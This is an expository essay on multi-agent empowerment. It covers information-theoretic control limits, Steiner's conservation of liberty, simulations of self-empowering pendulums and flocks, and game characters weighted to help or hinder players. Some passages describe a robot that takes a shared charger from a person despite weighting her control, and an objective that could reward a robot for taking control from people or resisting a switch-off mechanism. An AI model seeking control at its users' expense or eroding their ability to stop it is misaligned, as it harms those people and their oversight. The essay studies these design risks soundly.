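Abel and colleagues wanted the more general law to define plasticity, which is how far an agent's observations influence its actions. They define it as the directed information from observations to actions, maximized over the set of environments under consideration. An agent has no plasticity if it always behaves the same way or if its actions depend only on how much time has passed.

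For any one agent in any one environment, they prove that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. The proof relies on the symmetry of their definitions. An agent is a rule that turns the history so far into a next action, and an environment is a rule that turns it into a next observation, so swapping the two names turns every agent into an environment. The same flow of information from agent to environment counts as both the agent's empowerment and the environment's plasticity. Since both rules are given, the result involves no maximum over policies, and "empowerment" here means effective empowerment.

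An agent's environment can be another person. In an example from Abel and colleagues, Alice and Bob play poker, and each one's actions are the other's observations, so Alice's empowerment equals Bob's plasticity. When her empowerment rises, his plasticity rises by the same amount, but this equality does not require his empowerment to fall. The players do compete for control because the stock of chips is fixed. A player with more chips can place more bets, and each chip Alice wins is one Bob loses.

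Influence can also disappear without passing to anyone else. Abel and colleagues point out that even the most powerful agent has no empowerment in an environment that does not respond to its actions. If Ben stops looking at Ana's cards, her influence over him falls to zero, but his influence over her need not grow.

They do prove a limit, which they describe as a tension between plasticity and empowerment. Take one stretch of an agent's actions and one stretch of its observations. The agent's empowerment from those actions to those observations, plus its plasticity from those observations to those actions, cannot exceed

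$$m = \min\{N_O \log_2 |\mathcal{O}|,\; N_A \log_2 |\mathcal{A}|\}$$

where $N_O$ and $N_A$ are the numbers of observations and actions in the two stretches, and $|\mathcal{O}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of possible observations and actions at each step. (The paper prints $b - a$ for the length of a stretch from $a$ to $b$, but a stretch that includes both ends has $b - a + 1$ steps. Otherwise a single step could carry no information.) The limit is tight. Some agents reach it with empowerment alone, which forces their plasticity to zero, and others with plasticity alone.

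Abel and colleagues imagine a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and a coin toss sets the light, so the mouse can learn from the light but cannot affect it. The lever works a little more reliably in each room to the right. In the last room, the mouse controls the light completely and has nothing to learn from it.

On its face, this is a trade-off within a single agent. But when Ben is Ana's environment, her plasticity is his empowerment, and the theorem becomes a limit on how much the two can influence each other:

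$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{Ana}} + \mathfrak{E}_{\text{Ben}} \le m$$

With two colours and two days, the limit $m$ is 2 bits. The last two rows of the card table reach it, so either person can gain influence there only if the other loses some. In the other rows, both could still gain. A third day would raise the limit to 3 bits, and four colours over two days would raise it to 4. The limit applies to one pair of stretches at a time, so people can still take turns, with Ana leading this week and Ben the next.

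Directed information also misses some of what we ordinarily call influence. Abel and colleagues note that an agent in a deterministic environment has no plasticity, because the environment could not have turned out differently given what the agent did. Suppose Ben picks each card by applying a fixed rule to the cards Ana has shown. His measured influence on her is zero, even if she studies every card he plays and chooses hers accordingly.

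The law also covers only two parties. If Ana and Ben both operate a lamp, Ana's environment is Ben and the lamp together. The law divides what passes between Ana and that combination, but it gives no rule for dividing control of the lamp between her and Ben.

### A law of conservation of liberty

The political philosopher Hillel Steiner argued that the total amount of liberty is fixed. In *How Free* (1983), he asked whether citizens of classical Athens were more or less free than people in modern welfare states. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), he concluded that there can be no "absolute loss of (or gain in) individual liberty".

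His argument depends on a narrow definition of freedom. A person is unfree to do something if, and only if, another person's action makes it impossible. Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, uses the same definition and shows how strict it is. If my neighbour builds a wall around his garden, I am unfree to enter only if climbing the wall is impossible for me, not just extremely hard. If he leaves a door open but credibly threatens to kill me if I walk through it, I am still free to enter.

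Steiner applies the definition to fully specified acts, such as fetching a particular can of beer at a particular moment, and holds that only one person at a time can be free to do each one. He writes that Boris Becker and John McEnroe were both free to compete at Wimbledon in 1990 but cannot both have been free to win it.

It seems to follow that new options do not add to the total. The Athenians had no refrigerators, so none of them could fetch a beer from one. We can, but we are also not free to open our neighbours' refrigerators. *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (1996), a review of the book, explains that under this law, each time I put a beer in my refrigerator and become free to fetch it, my neighbour becomes unfree to fetch it. Steiner confirmed to the reviewer that, on his view, such "unoptions" always grow in step with options.

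If only one of two people is free to drink a beer, that person's freedom and the other's unfreedom cancel out. A third person adds a second unfreedom, so subtracting unfreedoms from freedoms no longer gives zero. The total stays constant if we instead measure each person's liberty as the fraction of objects they are free to use. In a house with ten objects, each of which exactly one person is free to use, these fractions add up to 1 for any number of residents. An eleventh such object changes the fractions but not their sum.

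Steiner's measure of freedom differs from empowerment. If Ana and Ben's household gets a second car, their total empowerment rises from 4 to 6 bits. By Steiner's reckoning, Ana's new freedom to drive her car comes with Ben's new unfreedom to drive it, so the total stays the same. If an accident that nobody caused left them both unable to drive, each would lose 2 bits of empowerment, but neither would be unfree in Steiner's sense, because no person's action prevents them from driving.

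The review disputes the step about fully specified acts. Becker and McEnroe were each free to concede the match, because neither conceded and so neither made it impossible for the other. Two people can therefore have the same freedom at the same time. Similarly, I can be free to take a seat on a bus because nobody else is going to take it. POWER and empowerment are also measured with other people's behaviour held fixed, which is why two chess beginners can both have the power to win. Steiner gets a constant total because his definition of freedom includes only what everyone could exercise together.

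In his dissertation on Steiner's theory of justice, *Das Recht auf gleiche ursprüngliche Freiheit*, Berblinger (2000) concludes that the assumption that total freedom is constant fails on the theory's own terms. He builds on Carter's method of measuring freedom by the physical extent of the actions open to a person. He argues that Steiner's conclusions change decisively without this assumption, and then asks whether communal property could increase freedom.

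Carter's article is about power over people, not Steiner's law, but it weakens the looser idea that one person's power is always another's lost freedom. If Ana persuades Ben by rational argument, she has exercised power over him, but he is as free as before. Someone can also lose freedom without anyone gaining power over them. In one of Carter's cases, the Australian government fences off the outback, which makes a resident of Milan unfree to enter it even if she never meant to go.

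Whether the total is fixed affects how taking freedom from some people can be justified. *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3* considers the abolition of slavery in the United States, which freed some 12 percent of the population but also took certain freedoms away from other people. If liberty is conserved, abolition cannot have increased it, and the case for abolition must rest entirely on who holds the liberty. The reviewer of Steiner's book finds the zero-sum view "uncompelling" but sees its main interest in the implication that nobody can justify invading some people's liberty by saying that it increases the total.

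### When one agent's gain must be another's loss

Control measured in bits is zero-sum only if the agents already use all the capacity they share and cannot change anything that would increase it. Ana and Ben meet both conditions when they take turns with the single lamp on the staircase. If they can install another lamp, the second condition no longer holds.

Even when the agents use all the capacity, they exchange control one for one only if the limit on the sum of their rates binds. That limit binds for the radiators over part of their range, but not for the touching agents in the corridor when one had to give up all its control for the other to gain a fraction of a bit.

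Measuring control in bits also doesn't rule out the justification that Steiner's law would exclude. Suppose Ana and Ben have a lamp each, and Ben has to obey Ana. She controls both lamps and has 2 bits, while he has none. The total is the same as when each controlled one lamp, so his loss equals her gain. But in the vote with a random tie-break, two independent voters who toss coins have 0.19 bits each, while one person who casts both votes has 1 bit. Giving Ana both votes would therefore raise the total from 0.38 bits to 1, and someone who cared only about the total would do it.

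## What do agents do to each other when each maximizes its own control?

In Capdepuy's environment with two states, two agents that each maximized their own empowerment both ended up with less than they could have had. Shah and colleagues simulated agents with moving bodies, using two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips and flocks of 100 and 125 agents. These agents had no task. At each moment, every agent did whatever most increased its own empowerment or, in some runs, that of another agent it served.

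### A signal to one's own future

Suppose Ana and Ben work in adjoining rooms. Each has a heat pump that can warm or cool the room, but the wall is thin, so each pump also affects the other room. Ana cares only about the temperature in her own room, which depends on her actions, Ben's actions and random draughts. Shah and colleagues treat Ana's actions as a signal to her own future state, and they treat Ben's actions as noise, like the draughts. Because each agent watches a different outcome, this is an interference channel rather than a multiple-access channel.

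A temperature can take infinitely many values, so without noise it could carry unlimited information. The method therefore gives every sensor some noise. It also needs a shortcut, because nobody has a general way to calculate channel capacity for complicated physical systems. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, found one for a single agent by assuming that its actions are weak, so that twice the push has twice the effect. Shah and colleagues extend it to several agents. Their program repeats five steps throughout the simulation:

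1. It works out where the system would go over a short period if nobody acted, and how a small action by each agent would change every agent's state at the end of that period.
2. For each agent, it adds the effect of everyone else's actions to the sensor noise.
3. It distributes that agent's budget, which limits the average squared size of its actions, in the way that carries the most information to the agent's own sensor.
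4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for all the agents until their plans stop changing and so form a Nash equilibrium.
5. Each agent takes the action that most increases its empowerment at the next moment, on the assumption that the others do nothing.

The plans in steps 2 to 4 serve only to calculate empowerment. Agent $n$'s empowerment in bits is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{|F_{nn}S_nF_{nn}^\top + \Sigma_n|}{|\Sigma_n|}, \qquad \Sigma_n = Z_n + \sum_{m \neq n} F_{nm}S_mF_{nm}^\top$$

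The matrix $F_{nm}$ gives the effect of agent $m$'s actions on what agent $n$ senses, $S_n$ describes the spread of agent $n$'s planned actions, $Z_n$ is the sensor noise and $\Sigma_n$ is the total noise. The vertical bars denote a determinant, which measures how widely the outcomes spread. The formula therefore compares the spread of outcomes when the agent acts with the spread that noise alone would produce. (Shah and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give the same quantity in a different unit.)

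Engineers call step 3 water-filling. Suppose Ana has a budget of 4 to divide between the temperature of her room, where the noise is 1, and the lighting, where it is 3. The best split can be found by imagining 4 units of water poured into a tank whose floor is at height 1 on the temperature side and height 3 on the lighting side. The water rises to a height of 4, so it is 3 deep over temperature and 1 deep over lighting. Ana therefore puts 3 into temperature and 1 into lighting, which gives her 1.21 bits.

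If Ben's pump then raises the noise in Ana's temperature to 9, her best plan is to spend the whole budget on lighting, which leaves her with 0.61 bits. Her new plan may change the noise in Ben's room, so the program has to recalculate his plan too.

### Two growing budgets

An agent that cares about only one quantity has nothing to divide and spends its whole budget on that quantity. Suppose Ana and Ben care only about temperature, and the wall is so thin that each pump affects both rooms equally. If their budgets are $P_1$ and $P_2$ and the draughts contribute noise $N$, Ana's empowerment is

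$$\mathfrak{E}_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{P_1 + N + P_2}{N + P_2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{P_1}{N + P_2}\right)$$

The table uses $N = 1$.

| Ana's budget | Ben's budget | Ana (bits) | Ben (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.29 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.496 | 0.496 |

Suppose Ana and Ben both start with a budget of 1. If only Ana's grows to 10, she gains 1 bit and Ben loses 0.23. If Ben then raises his budget to 10, Ana loses 0.83 bits, and each of them ends up only 0.17 bits above where they started. As long as their budgets are equal, each person stays below 0.5 bits however large the budgets become, because $P/(1+P)$ is always less than 1. Ana would have 0.5 bits with a budget of just 1 if Ben left his pump off.

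For example, the same arithmetic describes two people who each get a stronger assistant, though Shah and colleagues did not simulate people or assistants. The first to upgrade gains a lot of control, and the other then has good reason to upgrade too. When the second person upgrades, most of the first person's gain disappears.

Some evidence suggests that having the stronger assistant is an advantage. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models bought and sold belongings for the company's employees. Anthropic secretly varied which model represented each person, and people with the stronger model got better deals than people with the smallest one. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, 69 employees took part in December 2025, and those with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. But a better price does not measure control, and a sale can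 leave both sides better off.

The ceiling of 0.5 bits arises because Ana and Ben treat each other as noise. *A New Outer Bound and the Noisy-Interference Sum-Rate Capacity* (Shang, Kramer and Chen, 2007) lists the largest total that two agents can reach under various conditions. When each pump affects both rooms equally, that total is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + P_1 + P_2)$. With budgets of 10 it is 2.20 bits, or 1.10 each, and it keeps growing with the budgets. Ana and Ben can reach it by taking turns, each running their pump half the time at twice the power.

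A thicker wall makes taking turns unnecessary. Shang and colleagues prove that treating the other agent as noise loses nothing when the agents affect each other weakly enough. If a tenth of each pump's effect reaches the other room, the proof covers equal budgets of up to 400. With the same wall and budgets of 10, Ana and Ben would each have 1.67 bits, compared with 1.73 if the other's pump were off. If more than half of each pump's effect gets through, the proof doesn't apply at any budget.

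Very strong interference can also be harmless. If each pump affects the neighbour's room at least 3.3 times as much as the neighbour's own pump does, Ana and Ben can both have their full 1.73 bits with budgets of 10. Each occupant can then infer the neighbour's actions from the room's temperature and subtract their effect. An agent that treats its neighbour's actions as noise cannot do this.

### Why self-interested agents may not take turns

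*Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel* (Leshem and Zehavi, 2009) examines whether two radio transmitters would share two frequency bands if each used water-filling to maximize its own rate. The same formulas apply if Ana and Ben can each run a pump during the day and at night. Suppose each has a budget of 10 across both periods, and the wall lets through half of each pump's power. They could agree that Ana runs her pump only by day and Ben only by night.

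| Ana | Ben | Ana (bits) | Ben (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day only | Night only | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Uses both periods | Night only | 1.79 | 1.22 |
| Uses both periods | Uses both periods | 1.28 | 1.28 |

If Ben keeps to the night, Ana gains by spending a quarter of her budget at night too. She also does better using both periods if Ben does. The same is true for Ben, so they end up with 1.28 bits each instead of the 1.73 they would have had under the agreement. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best individual choice leaves both worse off.

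The dilemma occurs only at intermediate strengths of interference. Leshem and Zehavi show that when interference is weak, both agents are better off using both bands. When interference is strong enough, an agent whose neighbour uses both bands does best by using only one.

Water-filling may also never reach an equilibrium. Leshem and Zehavi describe three transmitters at the corners of a triangle, each of which interferes strongly with one neighbour's receiver. In the only equilibrium, every transmitter puts two thirds of its budget into the first frequency and one third into the second. But if the transmitters respond to each other in turn, they keep switching frequencies and never reach it. Wang (2025), in *Convergence of Iterative Water-Filling in Multi-User Non-Cooperative Power Control*, gives conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium and convergence to it from any starting point.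 These conditions require the agents' effects on each other to be weak enough.

Neither problem arises in Shah and colleagues' experiments, because each agent senses only one number, its own angle. Its best plan is to put the whole budget into the pattern of pushes that changes this angle most, however much noise the others create. The plans therefore settle after one round. How the agents affect each other depends on where they move in step 5.

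### Two pendulums and a tendon

Each agent in the pendulum experiment applies a turning force (torque) at its own hinge and looks 1.3 seconds ahead. It has the most control over its angle when its pendulum is upright, because a small push there determines which way the pendulum falls. A hanging pendulum tends to swing back after a push. Tiomkin and colleagues showed mathematically that empowerment depends on how sensitive a system is to the agent's actions. In their simulations, a single pendulum balanced upright without any reward for doing so.

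Shah and colleagues varied the two agents' maximum torques. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to reach the upright position and stay there, while the tendon restricted the weaker one. When their strengths were more similar, both could get upright together, and each had high empowerment, though generally less than a dominant agent had. Neither got upright with a maximum torque below about 0.5 in the simulation's units.

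Shah and colleagues describe the outcome with both pendulums upright as cooperative, although neither agent gives any weight to the other's control. Each agent has less control when the two are equally strong than it would if it were dominant, as with Ana and Ben when both have budgets of 10. But the agents' positions also matter in the pendulum example, where two agents of fixed strength can have little control or a lot, depending on whether they reach the upright position.

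In another set of runs, the right-hand agent maximized the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left-hand pendulum then got upright over a much larger range of torques, including some at which it had been too weak to right itself. Giving the right-hand agent more torque widened the range further. When each agent maximized its own empowerment, a strong agent had used the same tendon to restrict a weak one.

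The assumption that actions are weak is least reliable for a strong agent, whose pushes can take the system far from the path predicted in step 1, so the calculated bit values are approximate. The results for whether a pendulum ends up upright are more certain, because the simulation uses the full equations of motion. Similarly, the heat pumps' ceiling of 0.5 bits holds for arbitrarily large budgets only if the effects of the two pumps add up, and real machines reach their limits long before budgets get that large.

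### A flock without a common heading

In 1995, Tamás Vicsek and colleagues introduced a standard model of flocking in which agents move at a constant speed and turn towards the average heading of their neighbours. Shah and colleagues gave 125 such agents some control over their own turning, which each used to maximize its empowerment over its future heading. An "order parameter" measures how far the headings agree, from 0 if they cancel out to 1 if all the agents move the same way.

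Without the added control, the order parameter rose towards 1 and the agents' average empowerment fell steadily. Empowerment probably fell because neighbours on a common heading turn any straying agent back, so its own steering has little lasting effect. With the added control, average empowerment remained much higher and the order parameter stayed near 0. The agents began with random headings, formed filaments, and by 200 seconds had formed two opposing directional bands.

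Shah and colleagues observed the two bands but did not derive them mathematically. Neighbours within a band probably still move in nearly the same direction, so the disadvantage of agreement explains the lack of a single heading better than it explains why there are exactly two. The comparison is also with agents that don't steer for themselves, so it shows that self-interested agents can all keep more control than passive ones, but not whether another arrangement would give them even more.

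Competition for control in the flock is mostly local. An agent within 1.76 units of another affected the other's future heading about 700 times as much, on average, as one between 1.76 and 3.52 units away. Only about a tenth of all pairs were in the closer range. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest ignoring distant agents to simplify the calculation for large groups.

In a run with 100 agents, one leader maximized its own empowerment and the other 99 maximized the leader's. The 99 lined up with each other, the leader moved in the opposite direction, and the leader's empowerment rose. A small push can turn an agent either way when it faces directly against its neighbours, much like an upright pendulum. Shah and colleagues describe the result as the group giving up its own freedom of direction. A common heading also reduced the agents' empowerment in the flock without added control.

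### When other agents are more than noise

Agents that maximize a similar quantity can also come together. In *Intrinsically motivated collective motion* (Charlesworth and Turner, 2019), each agent has a simple eye and chooses the move that makes the largest number of distinct views available over the next four steps. Fifty of these agents formed a tight flock with an order parameter of about 0.98, even though the model had no rule for aligning or staying together.

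These agents need each other because they see only other agents. In a group that moves together, each member can change its view by shifting its position slightly, while a distant agent would see much the same thing wherever it went. Each agent also assumes that the others will keep moving in a straight line. *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (2023) found a similar aligned state in agents that keep many future paths open. The alignment broke down when noise disturbed either the agents' headings or their predictions of where the others would go.

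The contrast with the two bands does not isolate the effect of what agents sense, because the models also differ in their movement rules. In Shah and colleagues' model, Vicsek's rule already turns agents towards their neighbours, so they must resist that pull to keep control, whereas Charlesworth and Turner's agents have no such rule.

Earlier experiments in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2007) more directly varied what agents could sense. Two agents moved around a small grid and blocked each other's way. When they could sense each other's positions, some blocking raised their empowerment, but too much lowered it again. Blocking brought no gain when they couldn't sense each other's positions.

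With more agents on a larger grid, empowerment was highest at an intermediate density. An agent that senses only its neighbours has little to influence when few are nearby, but too many restrict its movement. Capdepuy and colleagues then let 1,000 agents seek more empowerment, each with a sensor that counted the others in the surrounding square of 49 tiles. The agents formed dense clusters, some surrounded by a ring of agents, but none of these structures lasted.

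Other agents can therefore increase an agent's control when they are part of what it senses, or reduce it when they only disturb what it senses. The interference channel only partly represents the first case, because each agent's sensor covers its own state and the calculation treats everything the others do as noise, even if the agent could learn to predict it. In step 5, each agent also assumes that the others do nothing. No agent can threaten another or offer it a bargain, so the dominance in the pendulum experiment reflects strength and position rather than strategy.

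These agents also have no use for the control they gain. Belikov (2026) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with this kind of reward may stay in a small area from which it can reach many states. Shah and colleagues leave combining empowerment with task rewards to future work. An agent with a destination might accept the flock's heading if the flock is going there anyway, and resist it otherwise.

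## What happens when an agent is told to raise or lower another's control?

In Shah and colleagues' flock with a leader, 99 agents maximized the leader's empowerment and gave no weight to their own. A designer can also make an agent weigh its own control against another's, or give the other's control a negative weight so that the agent acts to reduce it. Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues (2016) introduced this weighting in *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*.

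The proposal concerned creative partners. A drawing program with a negative weight on a person's empowerment might leave them only thick brushes or cold colours. The restriction could teach a painter something if it were temporary, but the rule has no condition for lifting it.

The group then tried the rule on computer-controlled characters in a small dungeon game, using a companion in 2016 and an adversary in 2018. A thesis summary from the Game AI Research Group (2020) describes both as qualitative, observational studies. The researchers built a few scenes and reported what the character did, but not how often. In the adversary study, they also moved the player themselves. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the program works through every possible sequence of moves, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. But the small scale makes it easier to see why a character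 acts as it does.

### Three kinds of control in one score

The player crosses rooms of tiles to reach a goal. The player and the character take turns, and each can step to a neighbouring tile or stay put. In some scenes they can also shoot. On its turn, the character scores each available action and takes the one with the highest score. As Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton define it in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), the score is

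$$\text{score}(a) = \alpha_C\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^C \mid a] + \alpha_P\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^P \mid a] + \alpha_T\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^T \mid a]$$

Here $\mathfrak{E}^C$ is the character's own empowerment and $\mathfrak{E}^P$ is the player's. $\mathfrak{E}^T$ is transfer empowerment, the capacity of the channel from the character's actions to the player's sensors. The $\alpha$s are fixed weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes of action $a$.

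The weight on its own empowerment keeps the character alive and mobile. Death reduces empowerment to zero, so the character avoids it without a separate penalty. The character helps the player if the weight on the player's empowerment is positive and hinders the player if that weight is negative.

These two weights are not enough to keep a companion with the player. When the companion is far away, none of its actions changes the player's empowerment, so the player's empowerment doesn't affect which action it chooses. When the two are close, they block each other's way, which lowers the empowerment of both. Control over the tiles around them is rivalrous, so the companion scores higher by moving away.

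The transfer term counteracts this. Transfer empowerment is zero when nothing the companion could do within its lookahead would change what the player senses, and the player senses other characters only within two tiles. A positive weight therefore draws the companion to positions from which it can affect the player. These positions can be far from the player. For example, a character that opens doors by remote control may have the most influence at the controls. The influence can also be harmful or helpful, so a companion has transfer empowerment whether it could shoot the player or shield them.

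In *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation*, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022) measure transfer empowerment as one agent's potential influence on another's next action, instead of on its sensors, so the influence has to pass through the other agent's decision. If Ana always calls "left" and Ben always turns left, her calls carry no information about his turns. But if he would have turned right had she called "right", she has 1 bit of transfer empowerment. The social influence reward, an earlier training signal, counts only the information that actions actually carry. Van der Heiden and colleagues added transfer empowerment to the agents' training reward so that partners would keep responding to each other. This improved the agents' performance in three simulated tasks where a speaker directs a listener to a target.

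### Looking ahead, with a random player

To score an action, the program first works out which states the player could face next, and which states could follow each of the player's replies. It then calculates the player's empowerment in the first set of states, and the character's own empowerment and transfer empowerment in the second, looking a further two or three moves ahead each time. Finally, it averages the results, weighting each state by its likelihood.

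The program needs a model of the player to estimate how likely each state is. It uses a very simple one, in which the player is equally likely to take any available action. An armed player therefore always seems to have some chance of shooting the companion, so the companion kept out of the player's line of fire. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017), Salge said the program assumed that the player was "kind of a psychopath".

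To solve this, the researchers added a "trust" rule that removes from the model any player action likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero. This raised the companion's expected empowerment near the player, although the map and weapons were the same. How rivalrous a situation looks to an agent can therefore depend on what it assumes about the other agent.

### The companion

The companion weighted the player's empowerment at 0.5, its own at 0.2 and transfer empowerment at 0.3, values the researchers found by experimenting. It looked two moves ahead for each empowerment calculation.

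In the first scene, an enemy was about to kill the player. The companion killed the enemy whenever the player's empowerment had any positive weight, even if the enemy didn't threaten the companion. But at first it acted only when the player was close to death. In many games, a character with one health point moves and shoots as well as one with ten, so an injury doesn't reduce empowerment until death falls within the steps the companion looks ahead. Salge told Quanta Magazine that the companion sometimes shot the player, because this made no difference to its score.

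Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore made the program assume that a character's actions fail more often as its health falls. At half health, half of its actions have no effect. A character on open ground that can step in four directions or stay put has $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits of empowerment over a single move at full health, but only 1 bit at half health. With this correction, the companion protected the player from injury as well as death.

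Another scene tested whether the companion would follow the player through a corridor. The companion's own empowerment is low there because it can move in only two directions. It would have stayed in the middle of the first room without the transfer term, but it followed the player when the transfer weight was at least 0.3. In open space, it preferred the tiles diagonal to the player, where it was close by but not in the way.

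In the last scene, enemies threatened the player and the companion at the same time. When the shot would only injure the player, the companion saved itself first and let the player take the shot, then killed the player's attacker before it could shoot again. When the player had one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself. The difference is probably due to the weights, which count each bit of the player's empowerment two and a half times as much as a bit of the companion's. An injury removes only part of the player's empowerment, while death removes all of it.

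### The adversary

*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) used the same score but gave the player's empowerment a negative weight. The default weights were 0.5 on the character's own empowerment, −0.5 on the player's and 0.1 on transfer empowerment, with a lookahead of three moves. The transfer weight stayed positive because an adversary, like a companion, must be able to affect the player.

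In the first experiment, a wall with a narrow gap at each end separated the character from the player in an arena. The character had a weapon that works at a distance. The researchers call the character with the default weights an opportunist. It stayed on its own side, away from the gaps, where its empowerment would have been low, and killed the player with two shots if they crossed to that side.

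They then cut the weight on the character's own empowerment to 0.1 (a caption in the paper gives 0) and changed the weight on the player's to −1. The character became a "daredevil" that chased and shot the player. When the player also had a weapon, the character dodged and kept its distance.

The second experiment took place on a platform surrounded by lava, which took away a health point for each turn a character spent in it. The researchers changed what the character could do but not the score.

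| The character's abilities | What it did |
|---|---|
| Move | Walked up to the player and blocked their way |
| Move and push | Pushed the player into the lava and blocked the way back |
| Move, push and heal | Pushed the player into the lava, then healed them whenever they were close to death |
| Fly and shoot, against a player who can attack only at close range | Escaped over the lava and came back to shoot when the player turned away |
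| Push and attack at close range, with a tile that restores health | Fought the player, and took the tile when its own health was nearly gone |

The character healed the player while still reducing their empowerment, keeping them alive but with too little health to get back to the platform. If the player had died, the character would have lost some of its own empowerment, because it would have lost someone to push and block. With less weight on its own empowerment, the character let the player die. A single helpful action is therefore poor evidence that an agent places a positive weight on another's empowerment.

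The third experiment tested whether the character would attack from a distance. The player had to walk past three turrets. The character was on the other side of a wall, with the tiles that triggered the turrets in front of it. The character's own empowerment gave it no reason to choose one trigger over another, because the shots did not affect what it sensed. Its transfer empowerment was highest around the trigger for whichever turret could hit the player. The character fired the correct turrets as the player passed, and waited between the triggers while the player was between turrets.

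As the player neared the goal and an open passage, the character left the triggers and attacked directly, at the risk of being shot. When the character started with one health point instead of two, it stayed where it was and shot from there.

The program still modelled the player as choosing moves at random. On the lava platform, for example, it treated the player as equally likely to follow the flying character into the lava as to make any other move. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest instead modelling a player who maximizes their own empowerment, since a real player is more likely to avoid an adversary than to attack it.

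### When a positive weight doesn't prevent harm

Changing the sign of the weight an agent put on another's control turned it from a companion into an adversary. But when two agents compete for the same control, an agent with a positive weight can act like one with a negative weight. For example, suppose a household robot and Ana's electric car share one charger. If the robot takes the charger, it can reach 8 places and Ana can reach 2 on foot, so it has 3 bits of empowerment and she has 1. If it leaves the charger to her, she has 3 bits and it has 1. The table leaves out transfer empowerment.

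| Weight on the robot's control | Weight on Ana's control | Score for taking the charger | Score for leaving it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 | Leaves it |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Either |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.6 | Takes it |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | Takes it |

The robot in the third row gives Ana's control a positive weight but still takes the charger, as does the robot in the last row, which is trying to disempower her. The two would behave differently if they could open a gate for Ana without losing any control themselves. A robot that gives her control any positive weight would open the gate, and one that gives it a negative weight would keep the gate shut.

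In general, a robot with weights $\alpha_R$ on its own control and $\alpha_A$ on Ana's takes an action that gains it $g$ bits and costs her $l$ bits if

$$\alpha_R\, g > \alpha_A\, l$$

Giving Ana's control more weight protects her only up to a point. Suppose the robot in the first row could reach 64 places with the charger instead of 8. Taking the charger would then give the robot 6 bits of control and a score of 2.5, while leaving it would still score 2.4. The robot would take it, even though it gives Ana's control more than twice as much weight as its own. The more an agent can do with a shared resource, the more weight it must give the other person's control before it will leave the resource alone.

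Salge told Quanta Magazine that his group had adjusted the game companion to give the player's empowerment a little more weight than its own. The extra weight is enough to protect the player when control is exchanged one for one. But no weight can prevent harm that the measure misses, as when the companion shot a player with health to spare and the player's measured loss was zero bits. The correction for health solved that problem by including the injury in the measure.

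### From game characters to robots

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes combining the same kinds of empowerment as a general guide for robots. The three laws come from Isaac Asimov's science fiction and require robots to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order of priority. In the proposal, human empowerment replaces protection, transfer empowerment partly replaces obedience, and the robot's own empowerment replaces self-preservation.

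A simulation shows how a robot told to raise a person's empowerment can protect them. A laser blocks the person's way but doesn't harm the robot, which can block the beam with its body. Standing in the beam maximizes the person's empowerment only when they are close enough to walk through, so that is when the robot has a reason to do it.

Salge and Polani also reversed the direction of transfer empowerment, which in the dungeon game ran from the character's actions to the player's sensors. They recommend that it run from the human's actions to the robot's sensors, partly because of rivalry. They call control over a shared variable "a limited resource", because if one agent has all of it, the other has none.

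In another of their simulations, a safety mechanism switches the robot off whenever a person comes within a set distance. Around that distance, the person can stop the robot by stepping towards it, so human-to-robot transfer empowerment rises. The robot's own empowerment begins to fall there, because the robot is losing control over its position to the person. Conversely, robot-to-human transfer empowerment could reward a robot for taking control away from a person.

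Salge and Polani's other reason is that they think people should not have the burden of adapting to the robot. A robot can raise human-to-robot transfer empowerment by responding reliably to the person, for instance by moving in the same direction as the person whenever it can see them. The person can then learn to steer it with gestures. Robot-to-human transfer empowerment would instead rise when the person responded reliably to the robot.

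They do not settle how much weight each term should have. A strict order of priority, like Asimov's, would in practice mean maximizing human empowerment alone, because the lower priorities would matter only in a tie, and almost any two actions differ at least slightly in their effect on the human. It could also have absurd results, such as letting every robot on Earth be destroyed to spare one person a scratch. A weighted sum avoids this, but someone has to choose the weights.

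Salge and Polani conjecture that a robot could do without the other two terms if it maximized human empowerment far enough into the future. It would keep itself working and respond to people because both would give people more control later. In the charger example, the robot would take the charger only if that gave Ana more control in the long run. But the calculation becomes much harder as the lookahead grows, and a short lookahead can be misleading. Salge and Polani compare the problem to environmental laws, which limit people's options now in order to prevent damage later.

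### More than one person

Salge and Polani's model contains only one human. They say they have not considered true multi-agent empowerment, because the usual calculation fixes each sequence of actions in advance, which leaves out how people react to each other as they act. Even if the calculation included these reactions, it would not determine whose empowerment the robot should raise.

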